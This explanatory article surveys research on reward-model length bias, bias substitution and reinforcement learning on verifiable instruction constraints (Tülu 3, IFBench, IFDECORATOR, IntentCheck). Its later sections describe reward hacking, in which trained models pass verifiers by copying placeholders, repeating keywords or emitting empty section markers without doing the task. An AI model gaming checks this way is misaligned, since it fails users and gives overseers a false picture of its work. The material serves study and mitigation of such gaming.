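Reward models trained on ordinary preference pairs tended to favour longer answers, which corresponds to a positive $b$. Developers have since worked to remove that tendency, and some newer reward models penalise length.

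*One Bias After Another* tested this with school mathematics problems, whose answers can get longer without becoming more or less correct. For each problem, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a correct answer averaging 171 words and an incorrect one averaging 184. The same model then padded the correct answer to an average of 477 words. A reward model that scores answers on correctness should rate the correct answer above the incorrect one as often after the padding as before.

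None of the five reward models judged correctness independently of length. An older one, based on the DeBERTa language model, performed at chance when the answers were of similar length but usually chose the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models scored short wrong answers above long correct ones. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. A fairly small model wrote the padding and may have added mistakes, so the long answers may have deserved some of the penalty.

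The reversal also depends on what the answers contain. Across the varied answers in RewardBench 2, the newer Skywork-Llama-8B still tended to give longer answers higher rewards, though less strongly than the DeBERTa model (correlations of 0.267 and 0.611). A reward model can penalize padding in a mathematics answer and still reward length elsewhere, either because longer answers there contain more useful information or because some of the old bias remains.

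A reward model with a negative $b$ may rank the 48-word vaccine explanation first, but it would do the same if the prompt had no limit. A test of word limits that includes only maximum lengths would count this as success. Scoring the same two answers without the limit, or using a prompt that sets a minimum length, would expose the problem.

Researchers have proposed many ways to correct length bias:

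- *Subtracting a penalty.* The simplest method takes a fixed amount off the reward for each word or token.
- *Fitting a curve.* Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that reward rose steadily with length among short answers, then levelled off and sometimes dipped. They train a small model to predict reward from length alone, then train the reward model to be uncorrelated with those predictions.
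- *Changing the data.* Kim, Oh and Lee, in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, create extra pairs of answers designed to separate content from verbosity.
- *Editing the reward model's internal activations.* *One Bias After Another* averages the activations for padded answers and for concise ones, takes the difference as a "length direction", and removes that component before the model computes its score.

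The last method reduced the correlation between length and reward in the DeBERTa model from 0.611 to 0.067. The five reward models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

Average accuracy can be misleading when judging such corrections. In the data that Zhao and colleagues used, the preferred answer was the longer one in 58% of test pairs, so a reward model that always scored the longer answer higher would be 58% accurate. Their correction lowered accuracy on the pairs where the longer answer was preferred, raised it on the rest and slightly reduced it overall. They argue that this should happen when a reward model stops using length as a shortcut.

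All four methods are designed to bring $b$ towards zero. None is designed to raise $c$, the penalty for breaking a limit that the prompt sets, and some could lower it. For example, removing the length direction may remove some of the information needed to detect that an answer exceeds 50 words. The published tests of that method did not check for this.

*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to what constraints require, with a method that analyses each prompt and adjusts the length correction to suit it. A fixed correction treats a request for a one-line definition the same as a request for a detailed report. Bu and colleagues found that existing methods often overcorrect and perform poorly as a result.

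### Whether removing one bias strengthens another

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that correcting one bias can push a model towards another because surface features of answers occur together. Expressions of doubt take up words, for example, so shorter answers may also sound more confident. Reward models tend to score confident answers higher. In *One Bias After Another*, which shares three authors with *Reward Bias Substitution*, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure".

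A simple case shows the mechanism. Suppose the length and confidence of the starting model's answers follow a joint normal distribution, and the reward is a weighted sum of the two. By the formula for the best model under a KL penalty, changing the weight on length by $\Delta b$ changes average confidence by

$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = \frac{\text{Cov}(\text{length}, \text{confidence}) \cdot \Delta b}{\beta}$$

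Suppose length and confidence, both measured in standard deviations, have a correlation of −0.3. With $\beta = 1$, lowering the weight on length by 1 makes answers one standard deviation shorter and 0.3 standard deviations more confident. If the two features were uncorrelated, confidence would stay the same.

In the simple case, confidence rises because the starting model's short answers tend to be its confident ones. The reward for confidence never changes, although Lamparth and colleagues describe the effect as optimisation pressure moving from one feature to another.

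In their main experiment, they trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, using Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model. They subtracted $\lambda$ points from the reward for every 100 tokens, set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting with four random seeds.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
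| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 = chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions and the tendency to give in to a user's wrong suggestion did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at the starting model's level, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage.

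It is weaker evidence for substitution. Stated confidence rose by 0.04, while accuracy fell by 0.15. The pressure to write less may have lowered accuracy directly, with little effect from confidence. Testing this would require holding confidence steady while shortening the answers.

The experiment is also an odd test of debiasing, because *One Bias After Another* lists this Skywork reward model among those that already overcorrect for length. Lamparth and colleagues added a further fixed penalty without first measuring how much bias there was to remove. Their result shows that pushing an already corrected reward towards shorter answers can do harm, but it doesn't establish that removing a real preference for length would do the same.

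A correction for length bias can appear to work when measured across prompts but leave a bias among answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues tested an existing correction that estimates the link between length and reward across many prompts. They applied it to *best-of-N* selection, in which a model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. On a set of general requests, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward across all prompts fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, all four newer reward models now gave higher scores to shorter answers, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original length bias had been in either direction.

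Best-of-N and GRPO compare only answers to the same prompt, so the correlation within a prompt is the one that matters. After the correction, the chosen answers were worse in two cases and better in two others, so a correction can fail to fix what it targets. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure other biases in this experiment, so the experiment can't show that one bias had replaced another.

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on reducing reward bias and found none that reported enough to rule out substitution. In five, some measure of true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the fall appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues re-evaluated them. Twelve others reported improvements in the trained model's answers but didn't track other biases. Substitution is therefore a plausible risk. One demonstration suggests that it happens, but nobody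 knows how common it is.

A general penalty on length is a poor replacement for a reward that depends on the prompt's word limit. It may bring more answers under 50 words, but it also shortens answers to prompts without a limit, and this experiment suggests that the shorter answers can be less accurate.

### What a ranking score leaves open

All three tests of broken constraints use answers that other models wrote in advance. A reward model's score on these tests is a reasonable guide to how well it will do in best-of-N selection. Malik and colleagues compared 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between the overall RewardBench 2 score and results on seven general tasks. The correlation was weaker for IFEval, the only task that measures checkable constraints.

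The score is a much poorer guide to training. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same starting model, Tülu 3 8B SFT, with PPO, a reinforcement learning method older than GRPO. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. These are five of the results:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Average after training |
|---|---|---|
| Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 54.5 |
| Based on Tülu 3 8B after its own reinforcement learning | 68.7 | 59.8 |
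| Based on Tülu 3 8B SFT | 55.6 | 60.7 |
| Based on Tülu 3 8B SFT, different training settings | 49.8 | 60.2 |
| Based on Tülu 3 8B SFT, trained on reversed preferences | 6.1 | 38.0 |

A very bad reward model made the trained model worse, but among decent ones a higher benchmark score brought no clear benefit. The highest-scoring one barely improved the starting model. Malik and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in starting points, which the benchmark score does not reflect. Both models descend from the Llama 3.1 8B base model, but the reward model was built on Meta's Instruct version, while the model in training was a Tülu 3 version.

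A ranking score also ignores the size of the difference between two rewards, which has a large effect on training. In the earlier example, the starting model writes the long vaccine explanation ten times as often as the short one. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.05, the value Malik and colleagues used. If the reward model scores the short answer 0.1 points higher, training raises the odds of that answer by a factor of only $e^2$, about 7.4, and the model still writes the long answer more often. If the difference is 0.5 points, the factor is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the trained model almost never writes the long answer. Both reward models would get a perfect score on a ranking test because both score the short answer higher.

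Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general limit. They construct four cases with the same reward model, bias correction and test answers, but different starting models. Any score computed from the test answers is identical in all four cases, even if it also uses the true quality of every answer. Yet after training, one case is a clean success, one improves but picks up another bias, one substitutes a new bias without improving, and one gets worse. Researchers can tell the cases apart only by training a model or running best-of-N selection and examining the resulting answers.

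Testing how a trained model handles constraints requires giving it prompts with tight limits and measuring both compliance and response quality. Malik and colleagues' averages over nine tasks combine too many skills to show what their trained models did when a limit conflicted with a request.

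## Tülu 3 trained on constraints that code can check

Pyatkin and colleagues measured both sides of the tradeoff in the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3. They took the model just after its preference training with DPO and trained it further with verifiers alone. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, but its win rate against a reference model on ordinary requests without constraints fell from 33.5% to 21.3%.

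### Prompts with up to six constraints

Each training prompt started as a request from Tülu 3's fine-tuning data. Pyatkin and colleagues added one to $n$ constraints to each request, varying $n$ from one to six. A prompt might read "Explain how vaccines work in at most 50 words. Include the word 'antibody' twice. Do not use any commas." Most of their experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 such prompts.

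The constraints came from IFEval's 25 types and from IFTrain, a set of 29 new types with their own verifiers. Some IFTrain constraints resemble things people ask for, such as two paragraphs with a divider between them. Others are artificial, such as putting every word in square brackets, or writing three paragraphs with an exact number of sentences and an exact number of words in each. A dictionary of conflicts between constraints kept contradictory pairs out of the same prompt, but it could not exclude a constraint that made the request itself hard to carry out.

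The reward for an answer $y$ is a sum over the prompt's constraints:

$$R(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i(y)\, m_i\, w_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the verifier's result for constraint $i$, and $m_i$ and $w_i$ are a multiplier and a weight that developers can set. If every constraint is worth one point, an answer that meets two out of three earns 2 points, whether or not it explains vaccines.

The sum gives partial credit, whereas *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, gives a positive reward only to answers that meet every condition. With GRPO, a model learns from a prompt only when its answers to that prompt earn different rewards. Suppose a model meets each of five constraints half the time, independently. On average, one answer in 32 meets all five, and in a group of 16 answers, the size Pyatkin and colleagues used, there is a 60% chance that none does. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the model would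 learn nothing from those groups. Under the sum, an answer that met four constraints would still earn more than one that met two, but a model could also earn most of the reward while always failing the same difficult constraint.

### IFBench and the gap in 2025

IFBench has 300 prompts, and none of its 58 constraint types comes from IFEval. The requests were held back from the public release of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. People checked that each constraint suited its request. Some constraints concern counting or format. Others require two statements for every question, sentences that each grow by a fixed number of words, or only words whose lengths are prime numbers.

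In 2025, many leading models scored above 80 on IFEval, but GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B scored below 50 on IFBench. The Tülu 3 checkpoint scored 81.1 on IFEval and 25.5 on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting, meaning that models had learned IFEval's particular constraints instead of a general skill.

That can't be the whole explanation, because IFBench is also harder. The team looked for challenging constraints, such as using only words with prime-number lengths, which anyone would find difficult. A smaller experiment gives cleaner evidence of overfitting, because it keeps the constraint types the same and changes only the numbers. For "at most N sentences", the team trained on values of N from 20 to 40 and tested on values from 1 to 20. Models trained on such separate ranges scored consistently lower on IFEval than models trained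 on the tested range. Difficulty may play some part here too, since practice with generous limits does little to teach a model to stop early.

IFBench scores have risen since 2025. Grok 4.3 leads Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a running comparison by an independent testing firm, with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. NVIDIA reports 82% for its own Nemotron 3 Ultra, 78% for Qwen3.5, 77% for GLM 5.1 and 74% for Kimi K2.6. Some of this progress may again come from training on similar constraints, since the constraint types and the training code are public. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found that frontier models with higher IFBench scores tended to give worse answers.

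### What helped with unfamiliar constraints

Training raised Tülu 3's IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6, although none of the training prompts came from IFBench. The gains varied by constraint type, with accuracy rising from 7.0% to 48.1% on word-level constraints, from 35.2% to 64.3% on formats, from 13.3% to 36.7% on sentence-level constraints, and only from 45.3% to 53.1% on counting.

Some of the test constraints closely resemble training constraints, so 44.6 probably overstates how well the model handles completely new ones. Both IFTrain and IFBench include a constraint that requires a given keyword at a given position in a given sentence. Another constraint in IFTrain requires the model to repeat the request unchanged, and one in IFBench requires it to repeat the request with the first word changed. Pyatkin and colleagues do not report separate scores for the test constraints that don't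 resemble any training constraint.

Three changes to the training data improved the results:

- *More constraints per prompt.* Models trained with up to five or six constraints did better than models trained with up to three, even though IFEval prompts contain at most three and IFBench prompts at most two.
- *More types of constraint.* Adding IFEval's types to the 29 in IFTrain raised IFEval scores most when all 25 were included. IFBench scores depended less on how many IFEval types the team added, but they too benefited from a larger and more varied set.
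- *Wider ranges of numbers.* Training on a range that included the tested values and went beyond them worked as well as training on the tested range, and often better.

The team also removed whole categories of constraints from training. Leaving out length or keyword constraints hurt IFEval scores the most, while leaving out letter case or format made almost no difference. The starting model already met 94.2% of IFEval's format constraints and 82.9% of its case constraints, so it had little left to learn, and the result doesn't show that skill with case and format carries over from other constraints. The starting model met only 68.6% of the length constraints. Full training raised that to 89.3%, though some of the gain may come from better counting.

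Models that reasoned before answering did best on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues applied the same method to base models, with a template for reasoning before answering. Llama 3.1 8B reached 54.1 and Qwen2.5-7B reached 53.7, while models that were already instruction-trained ended between 44.6 and 45.9. The base models also differed from the others in several other ways, including a much higher output limit, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

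The model also met constraints more easily when it already had an answer to rewrite. In a multi-turn version of IFBench, the model receives a request and a finished answer, then must rewrite the answer to meet a constraint. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained only on single-turn prompts, scored 71.7 on this version and 45.9 on the ordinary one. Training on both single-turn and multi-turn prompts raised the scores to 72.9 and 54.8.

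### What Tülu 3 lost

The first two rows of the table show successive stages of Tülu 3's training. The last two show models trained separately from the DPO checkpoint. Tülu 3's developers released the first, and Pyatkin and colleagues trained the second on constraints alone.

| Version of Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on example answers | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 | 76.2 | 65.9 |
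| After DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 | 68.7 |
| DPO, then the released model's RLVR | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 87.6 | 68.2 |
| DPO, then IF-RLVR | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 | 66.4 |

The paper's introduction reports a different increase on IFBench, from 28.9 to 45.9. The first figure is the released model's score, though that model was not the starting point, and the second matches the score the paper reports elsewhere for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

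In AlpacaEval 2, an LLM judge compares a model's answers to general requests with those of a reference model. DPO raised Tülu 3's win rate by 21.1 points, and training on constraints then lowered it by 12.2. Scores on school mathematics (GSM8K) and general knowledge (MMLU) fell by only 1.1 and 2.3 points. The model seems to have kept most of its knowledge and skill, even though its answers won fewer comparisons.

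The AlpacaEval requests had no verifiable constraints added, so a model that had only learned to favor a constraint when it conflicted with the request would have answered them as before. The drop on AlpacaEval therefore shows a broader change in how the model writes, which is a different problem from losing detail to a 50-word limit.

Two other comparisons in the table show that training can improve constraint compliance without making general answers worse. In this model, preference training with DPO raised the IFEval score by 8.3 points and also raised the win rate. The released model's RLVR stage, which combined IFEval-type constraints with mathematics problems, raised compliance slightly without lowering the win rate. General answers got worse when constraints were the only thing rewarded and compliance rose much more.

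The most extreme case is Qwen2.5-7B, trained from its base version. It scored 53.7 on IFBench, well above Tülu 3, but won 1.1% of AlpacaEval comparisons and solved 15.3% of GSM8K problems. Because it had never gone through ordinary instruction training, these low scores are not evidence that training made it worse. But they show that a model can do well on IFBench, by 2025 standards, and still be nearly useless as an assistant.

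### Answers to constrained prompts

Pyatkin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate answers to IFEval and IFBench prompts from 1 to 10 for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. The models had answered the prompts with the constraints included, but GPT-4.1 saw the prompts without them. On both benchmarks, the model met more constraints after IF-RLVR than before, but its answers got lower ratings.

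Hiding the constraint from the judge prevents it from rewarding compliance, but also hides the reason for an odd answer. A tiramisu recipe that never uses a word twice will look clumsy to a judge that doesn't know about the rule. The ratings therefore don't separate the quality that any answer would lose to the constraint from what a better answer could have kept.

In some IFBench prompts, an answer that follows the constraint can't serve the request. One constraint requires the model to output only the constraint's own sentence and ignore everything else, and another requires it to repeat the request without answering it. Pyatkin and colleagues say they checked the prompts by hand to avoid cases where a model could fulfil only the request or only the constraint, but these two types seem to be such cases. A model that obeys them more often must therefore get lower ratings.

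Similarly, three of IFTrain's 29 constraint types tell the model to copy text and not carry out the request or instruction. Training on those prompts rewards the model for ignoring the task, as the user asked. Nobody has tested whether this behavior spreads to prompts where the user wants the model to follow the constraint and do the task.

In the tiramisu prompt, the request for a recipe conflicts with the ban on repeated words. According to Pyatkin and colleagues, many models write a proper recipe and repeat words, while models trained with IF-RLVR tend to obey the ban at the recipe's expense. The ban is one of the IFTrain constraints, so the trained models had practised it. Neither response is clearly wrong, since a recipe that can use "the" and "mascarpone" only once will inevitably be strange.

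Their other example has no such excuse. A flower shop sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and every 1-yuan cut in price sells 25 more pots. The prompt asks which price cut gives the highest profit. The answer also has to be at least 972 words long, use "interview" at least five times, include four other keywords and highlight at least six sections. With a cut of $x$ yuan, the daily profit is

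$$(40 - x)(20 + 25x)$$

which is highest at $x = 19.6$, for a profit of 10,404 yuan. A model could work this out in a few lines and use the remaining 900 words to explain the method, with the keywords worked in. The trained model instead wrote the five keywords in bold, over and over.

This is the move from answer B to answer C in the vaccine example, which lowers quality without improving compliance. The constraints left ample room for a correct solution. Pyatkin and colleagues call this loss of quality over-optimization but don't report how often it happened. Some later developers add a separate check that an answer attempts the task.

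Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) later reproduced the problem with the same training constraints. In *LIFT* (unrelated to the length-instruction method of the same name), they trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain for 180 steps of GRPO. Its IFBench score rose from 27.0 to 43.0, but the median length of its answers to a separate set of prompts fell from 114 words to 28.5, and to 18 after 390 steps. By step 180 the reward had reached its maximum, and some answers contained little more than the required words.

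The trained model's scores also fell slightly on two tests that score content as well as form, from 39.2 to 37.4 on AdvancedIF and from 32.4 to 31.6 on ComplexBench. These declines are small enough that chance could explain them. The sharp drop in answer length is much clearer evidence. It may also be one reason for Tülu 3's lower win rate, because LLM judges tend to prefer longer answers, but Pyatkin and colleagues do not report the length of Tülu 3's answers before and after training.

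### Adding a reward model to the verifier

As a remedy, Pyatkin and colleagues combined the verifiers with Tülu 3's own 8-billion-parameter reward model. The previous section described how poorly reward models detect broken constraints. Here that weakness matters less, because code checks the constraints and the reward model only has to judge whether the answer is good. If $V$ is the verifiers' reward and $S$ is the reward model's score, the final reward is

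$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The threshold of 7 is close to the reward model's average score. An answer that meets no constraint gets no bonus, however good it is.

Suppose the model samples four answers to the vaccine prompt: two full explanations over the limit (A), one sound short explanation (B) and one piece of filler under the limit (C). Assume that B scores above 7 and C scores below it. The table shows each answer's reward and the resulting GRPO advantage.

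| Answer | Verifier only: reward | Advantage | Mixed: reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (each of two) | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.76 |
| B | 1 | +1.00 | 2 | +1.68 |
| C | 1 | +1.00 | 0.5 | −0.15 |

The verifier alone promotes B and C equally, as before, while the mixed reward promotes only B.

But the penalty on poor answers works only if the model also samples a better compliant answer, such as B. With three copies of A and one of C, the filler's advantage is +1.73 whether its reward is 1 or 0.5. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group, so halving the only positive reward leaves the advantage unchanged.

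If a prompt has several constraints, each worth one point, the mixed reward lets quality make up for one broken constraint but not two. The quality gap between a good and a poor answer is 1.5 points, so a good answer that meets four out of five constraints earns 5, while a poor answer that meets all five earns 4.5.

| Test | Before | Verifier only | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
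| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

The mixed reward recovered 10.3 of the 12.2 points lost on AlpacaEval 2, but Tülu 3 kept 5.0 points of its 11.1-point gain on IFEval and only 4.5 points of its 19.1-point gain on IFBench. With 300 prompts, an IFBench score near 30 has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the remaining 4.5-point gain is uncertain.

The reward may not explain the whole difference. The mixed run lasted 1,100 steps with eight answers per prompt, while the standard setup used 16 answers, and a run of 2,000 steps took about a day. Less training could explain some of the missing compliance. Pyatkin and colleagues report only one threshold and one bonus size, so a better balance may exist. They also don't report the judge's ratings for this model's answers to constrained prompts. The recovery on AlpacaEval shows that ordinary answers improved,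 but it doesn't show that the keyword lists disappeared.

Yoon and colleagues tried a similar reward on the same Tülu 3 checkpoint, with an LLM judge in place of the reward model. A compliant answer earned a bonus of 0.1 if the judge rated it above average, and a poor one received no penalty. The trained model met the constraints in 28.1% of IFBench prompts when the original Tülu 3 was the judge and in 26.9% when a stronger model was. These scores are close to Pyatkin and colleagues' 30, so small gains on IFBench may be typical when training also rewards quality in this way.

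Goldstein and colleagues object that a general quality score doesn't show why an answer is poor. A strange but honest attempt at the tiramisu recipe and a list of repeated keywords could both score below 7, and both would lose half a point. They instead write requirements about content into the prompt and reward each one separately, with a language model as judge. In one of their tasks, a section on the ice hockey world championships must describe how the tournament began and be in German.

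Qwen2.5-7B trained on this data kept writing full answers, including in a version whose prompts resembled IFTrain's in form. But its IFBench score rose by only 0.8 points, compared with 16 when trained on IFTrain. That comparison favours IFTrain, which was designed to teach constraints like those in IFBench. The method suits drafting tasks whose required content someone can list in advance, and would need more work to handle the varied requests of ordinary users.

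NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* also describes a training stage that combined verifiable and judged instructions with preference data, to prevent "behavioral collapse" and preserve response quality. The model scored 82% on IFBench, so a high score is possible when training includes preference data. NVIDIA does not report results without that data, so its contribution to quality is unknown.

### The same constraints with DPO

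Verifiers can also supply data for DPO. If DPO on such data worked as well as GRPO, the advantage of IF-RLVR would come from checking which answers comply rather than from reinforcement learning. Pyatkin and colleagues tested this by training Tülu 3 with each method on the same prompts.

They first collected answers from five models to prompts with up to five constraints. For each prompt, they paired an answer that met every constraint with one that broke at least one. The resulting dataset had 31,751 prompts. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the answer that met every constraint. Each cell in the table shows the IFEval score, then the IFBench score.

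| Starting point | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 after fine-tuning on example answers | 76.9 / 25.2 | 85.8 / 28.6 |
| Tülu 3 after its ordinary DPO | 79.7 / 29.3 | 89.7 / 30.6 |

GRPO led by 9 to 10 points on IFEval, so it was clearly better at teaching familiar constraints. On IFBench, it led by 3.4 points from the earlier starting point and 1.3 from the later one. Both leads are within the margin of error, so they provide little evidence that GRPO was better at teaching unfamiliar constraints.

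One likely reason for the IFEval gap is that GRPO scores the model's own current answers, while DPO learned here from answers written by other models. The two answers in a DPO pair could also differ in style, length and content, so the constraint was only one of many differences that DPO might learn. Yuan and colleagues avoided this problem in their length-limit pairs by keeping the same two answers and changing only the limit.

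Good pairs were also hard to find. The best of the five models met every constraint in only 26% of prompts, and the worst in 6%. Of the fully compliant answers, 54% were to prompts with a single constraint and 2% to prompts with five. Selecting prompts that had a compliant answer therefore favoured easy ones. This limits DPO in practice, whereas GRPO can use any prompt where the model's answers receive different rewards.

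The same selection may have limited GRPO's score in this experiment. Starting from the same model, GRPO reached 30.6 on IFBench here and 44.6 in the main experiment. For unfamiliar constraints, the choice of prompts, and perhaps the length of training, seems to have mattered more than the choice between DPO and GRPO.

Pyatkin and colleagues did not measure judge ratings or AlpacaEval scores for these four models, so it is unknown whether DPO on verified pairs would have preserved more response quality than GRPO. That would be worth testing, because the preferred answers came from capable general models and were less likely to be lists of keywords.

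### Compliance that costs the user nothing

Some constraints forbid things that add little to an answer, so a model can comply without giving up content. *SciIF* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from IFEval that asks for an advertisement for a new diaper, entirely in JSON. Before training, Qwen3-8B introduced the advertisement with an explanatory sentence and wrapped it in a code block. After training, it returned only the JSON, as a program reading the output would need, without losing any of the advertisement.

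The training had a different purpose. Su and colleagues wanted models to solve university-level science problems while stating their units, assumptions and limits of validity. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 910 such problems and then applied reinforcement learning with the reward

$$R = 0.7\,R_{\text{compliance}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{correctness}}$$

so a correct answer earned something in its own right. Rules checked the required statements where possible, and language models judged the rest.

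The model then passed 450 of IFEval's 541 prompts, up from 435. It gained 48 prompts that it had failed before but lost 33 that it had passed. If training had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time, so the overall gain is weak evidence that the skill carried over.

Most new passes were on constraints that extra text can violate or that require exact control of form, such as length limits, letter case and forbidden words. Su and colleagues observed fewer preambles and less commentary around the answer. In another example, the trained model kept a blog post about Japan under 300 words by compressing details, while keeping it coherent. That example is closer to the vaccine prompt, because compression can remove something a reader would have wanted.

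The 450 passes are strict scores. Su and colleagues don't report loose scores, which wouldn't penalize many preambles. They also didn't rate the quality of the answers on IFEval, so their evidence that quality didn't fall comes from examples they chose.

Their science results are ambiguous on the same point. The base model answered 24.3% of the science problems correctly, and fine-tuning raised this to 30.2%. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 31.7% according to the main results but 25.7% according to the appendix. If the lower figure is right, reinforcement learning undid most of the gain from fine-tuning, even though correctness was part of the reward.

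## Answers that pass the check without doing the task

A verifier tests only what its programmer thought to test. Suppose a prompt asks for the title of a blog post in double angle brackets and shows the format as `<<title>>`. The verifier checks for text between the brackets, so a model that copies `<<title>>` passes without giving the user an actual title. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives this as an example of *reward hacking*, in which a model raises the measured reward without doing what developers wanted the reward to measure.

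The constraint doesn't require this loss. Any title fits between brackets, so the model complies no better by ignoring the request. The vaccine example shows the same change from answer B, a sound short explanation, to answer C, which is filler.

### Over-optimisation in Tülu 3

Guo and colleagues credit *Tulu 3* with the first study of this problem in constraint training. In trial runs on prompts with IFEval's constraint types, the Tülu 3 team gave 10 points for a pass and none for a fail. With a KL coefficient of only 0.01, the model learned to satisfy the verifier with meaningless text, which the team called over-optimisation.

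The problem may start sooner than the label "over-optimisation" suggests. The team also printed answers from a run with a coefficient of 0.1 as examples without over-optimisation, and most are sensible. When asked for the length of a pen without using three forbidden keywords, the model answered 14 to 15.5 centimetres. But when asked for five paragraphs separated by dividers, it appears to have written little more than the words "Paragraph 1" to "Paragraph 5", with nothing about the pen.

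The team's remedy was to release a checkpoint from before the end of the run. They tested the 8-billion-parameter model every 100 training steps and chose the checkpoint for its scores on mathematics and IFEval. Some other runs reached 84.8 on IFEval, against 82.4 for the released model, but tended to do worse on other tests.

Guo and colleagues describe this as early stopping. It limits the damage but gives up later improvements in skill along with later exploits, because a checkpoint contains everything the model has learned so far. IFEval can't help developers decide when to stop, because its verifiers accept the same empty answers. Developers need other tests to detect the problem.

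### Four kinds of exploit

Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on prompts with checkable constraints and sorted the exploits they saw into four patterns:

- *Format markers.* The model copies a placeholder, such as the word "title" or "name" in its brackets.
- *Lists.* It writes the right number of entries but puts nothing useful in them.
- *Repetition.* It reaches a required count by repeating a word or a letter.
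- *Structural delimiters.* It copies the section markers and leaves out the sections.

One prompt asked whether a restaurant review was positive or negative. The answer had to be in capitals, with at least two phrases in italics and fewer than three uses of the letter "y". The trained model wrote "IT IS ITALIC TEXT OF TEXT IS SO TEXT OF THE DAY", with italics in the right places. Another prompt supplied a passage about sport in Plymouth, asked which basketball team plays there, and required at least two placeholders in square brackets. The answer had placeholders for an author, a team, a place and a city, but never named the team, the Plymouth Raiders.

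Both prompts left plenty of room for a real answer, but they also illustrated the required format with a dummy phrase that the model could copy to pass the check. Copying it takes no knowledge of restaurants or basketball, so an untrained model probably does it occasionally, and GRPO reinforces any answer that passes. Training prompts without such illustrations might be harder to exploit this way, but Guo and colleagues did not test that.

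### Trap prompts and the hack rate

To measure the problem, Guo and colleagues wrote prompts that tempt a model into one of these shortcuts, and listed the patterns that would give it away. They call these traps *trip wires*, and on their project page, *Instruction Following Decorator*, they liken them to sting operations. The hack rate is the share of trap prompts on which the model takes the bait:

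$$\text{hack rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{d \in D_i} d(y_i)$$

Here $n$ is the number of trap prompts, $y_i$ is the model's answer to prompt $i$, and $D_i$ is the list of patterns for that prompt. Each pattern $d$ scores 1 if it matches the answer and 0 otherwise. The maximum is 1 if at least one pattern matches, so an answer that matches three patterns counts once. If the answers to 15 out of 100 trap prompts match a pattern, the hack rate is 15%.

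The reward never includes the result. Guo and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good when people use it as a target. If training penalised the listed patterns, the model could learn to avoid those exact strings and write something equally empty, such as "my title".

The hack rate is measured on prompts that researchers chose to encourage hacking, so the rate on ordinary prompts could be much lower. It also counts only exploits that match known patterns, so it misses a fluent paragraph that ignores the question.

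### IntentCheck

Guo and colleagues' remedy is a judge called IntentCheck. Their training already used two kinds of check: scripts for matters such as length and format, and a language model for matters such as style. IntentCheck adds a separate verdict on whether the answer does what the user wanted. An answer earns a reward of 1 only if it passes everything:

$$R(I,y) = V_{\text{intent}}(I,y) \wedge V_{\text{scripts}}(I,y) \wedge V_{\text{criteria}}(I,y)$$

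The judge, usually Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, receives the prompt without its strict constraints. It returns "no" if the answer fails to meet the objective, is logically incoherent, doesn't suit the type of request or is unsafe.

On the vaccine prompt, the full explanation exceeds the word limit and the judge should reject the filler, so only the sound short explanation gets a reward. IntentCheck is stricter than the mixed reward that Pyatkin and colleagues tried, which still reinforced filler when the only other answers were too long. Under IntentCheck, every answer in such a group gets zero reward, and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

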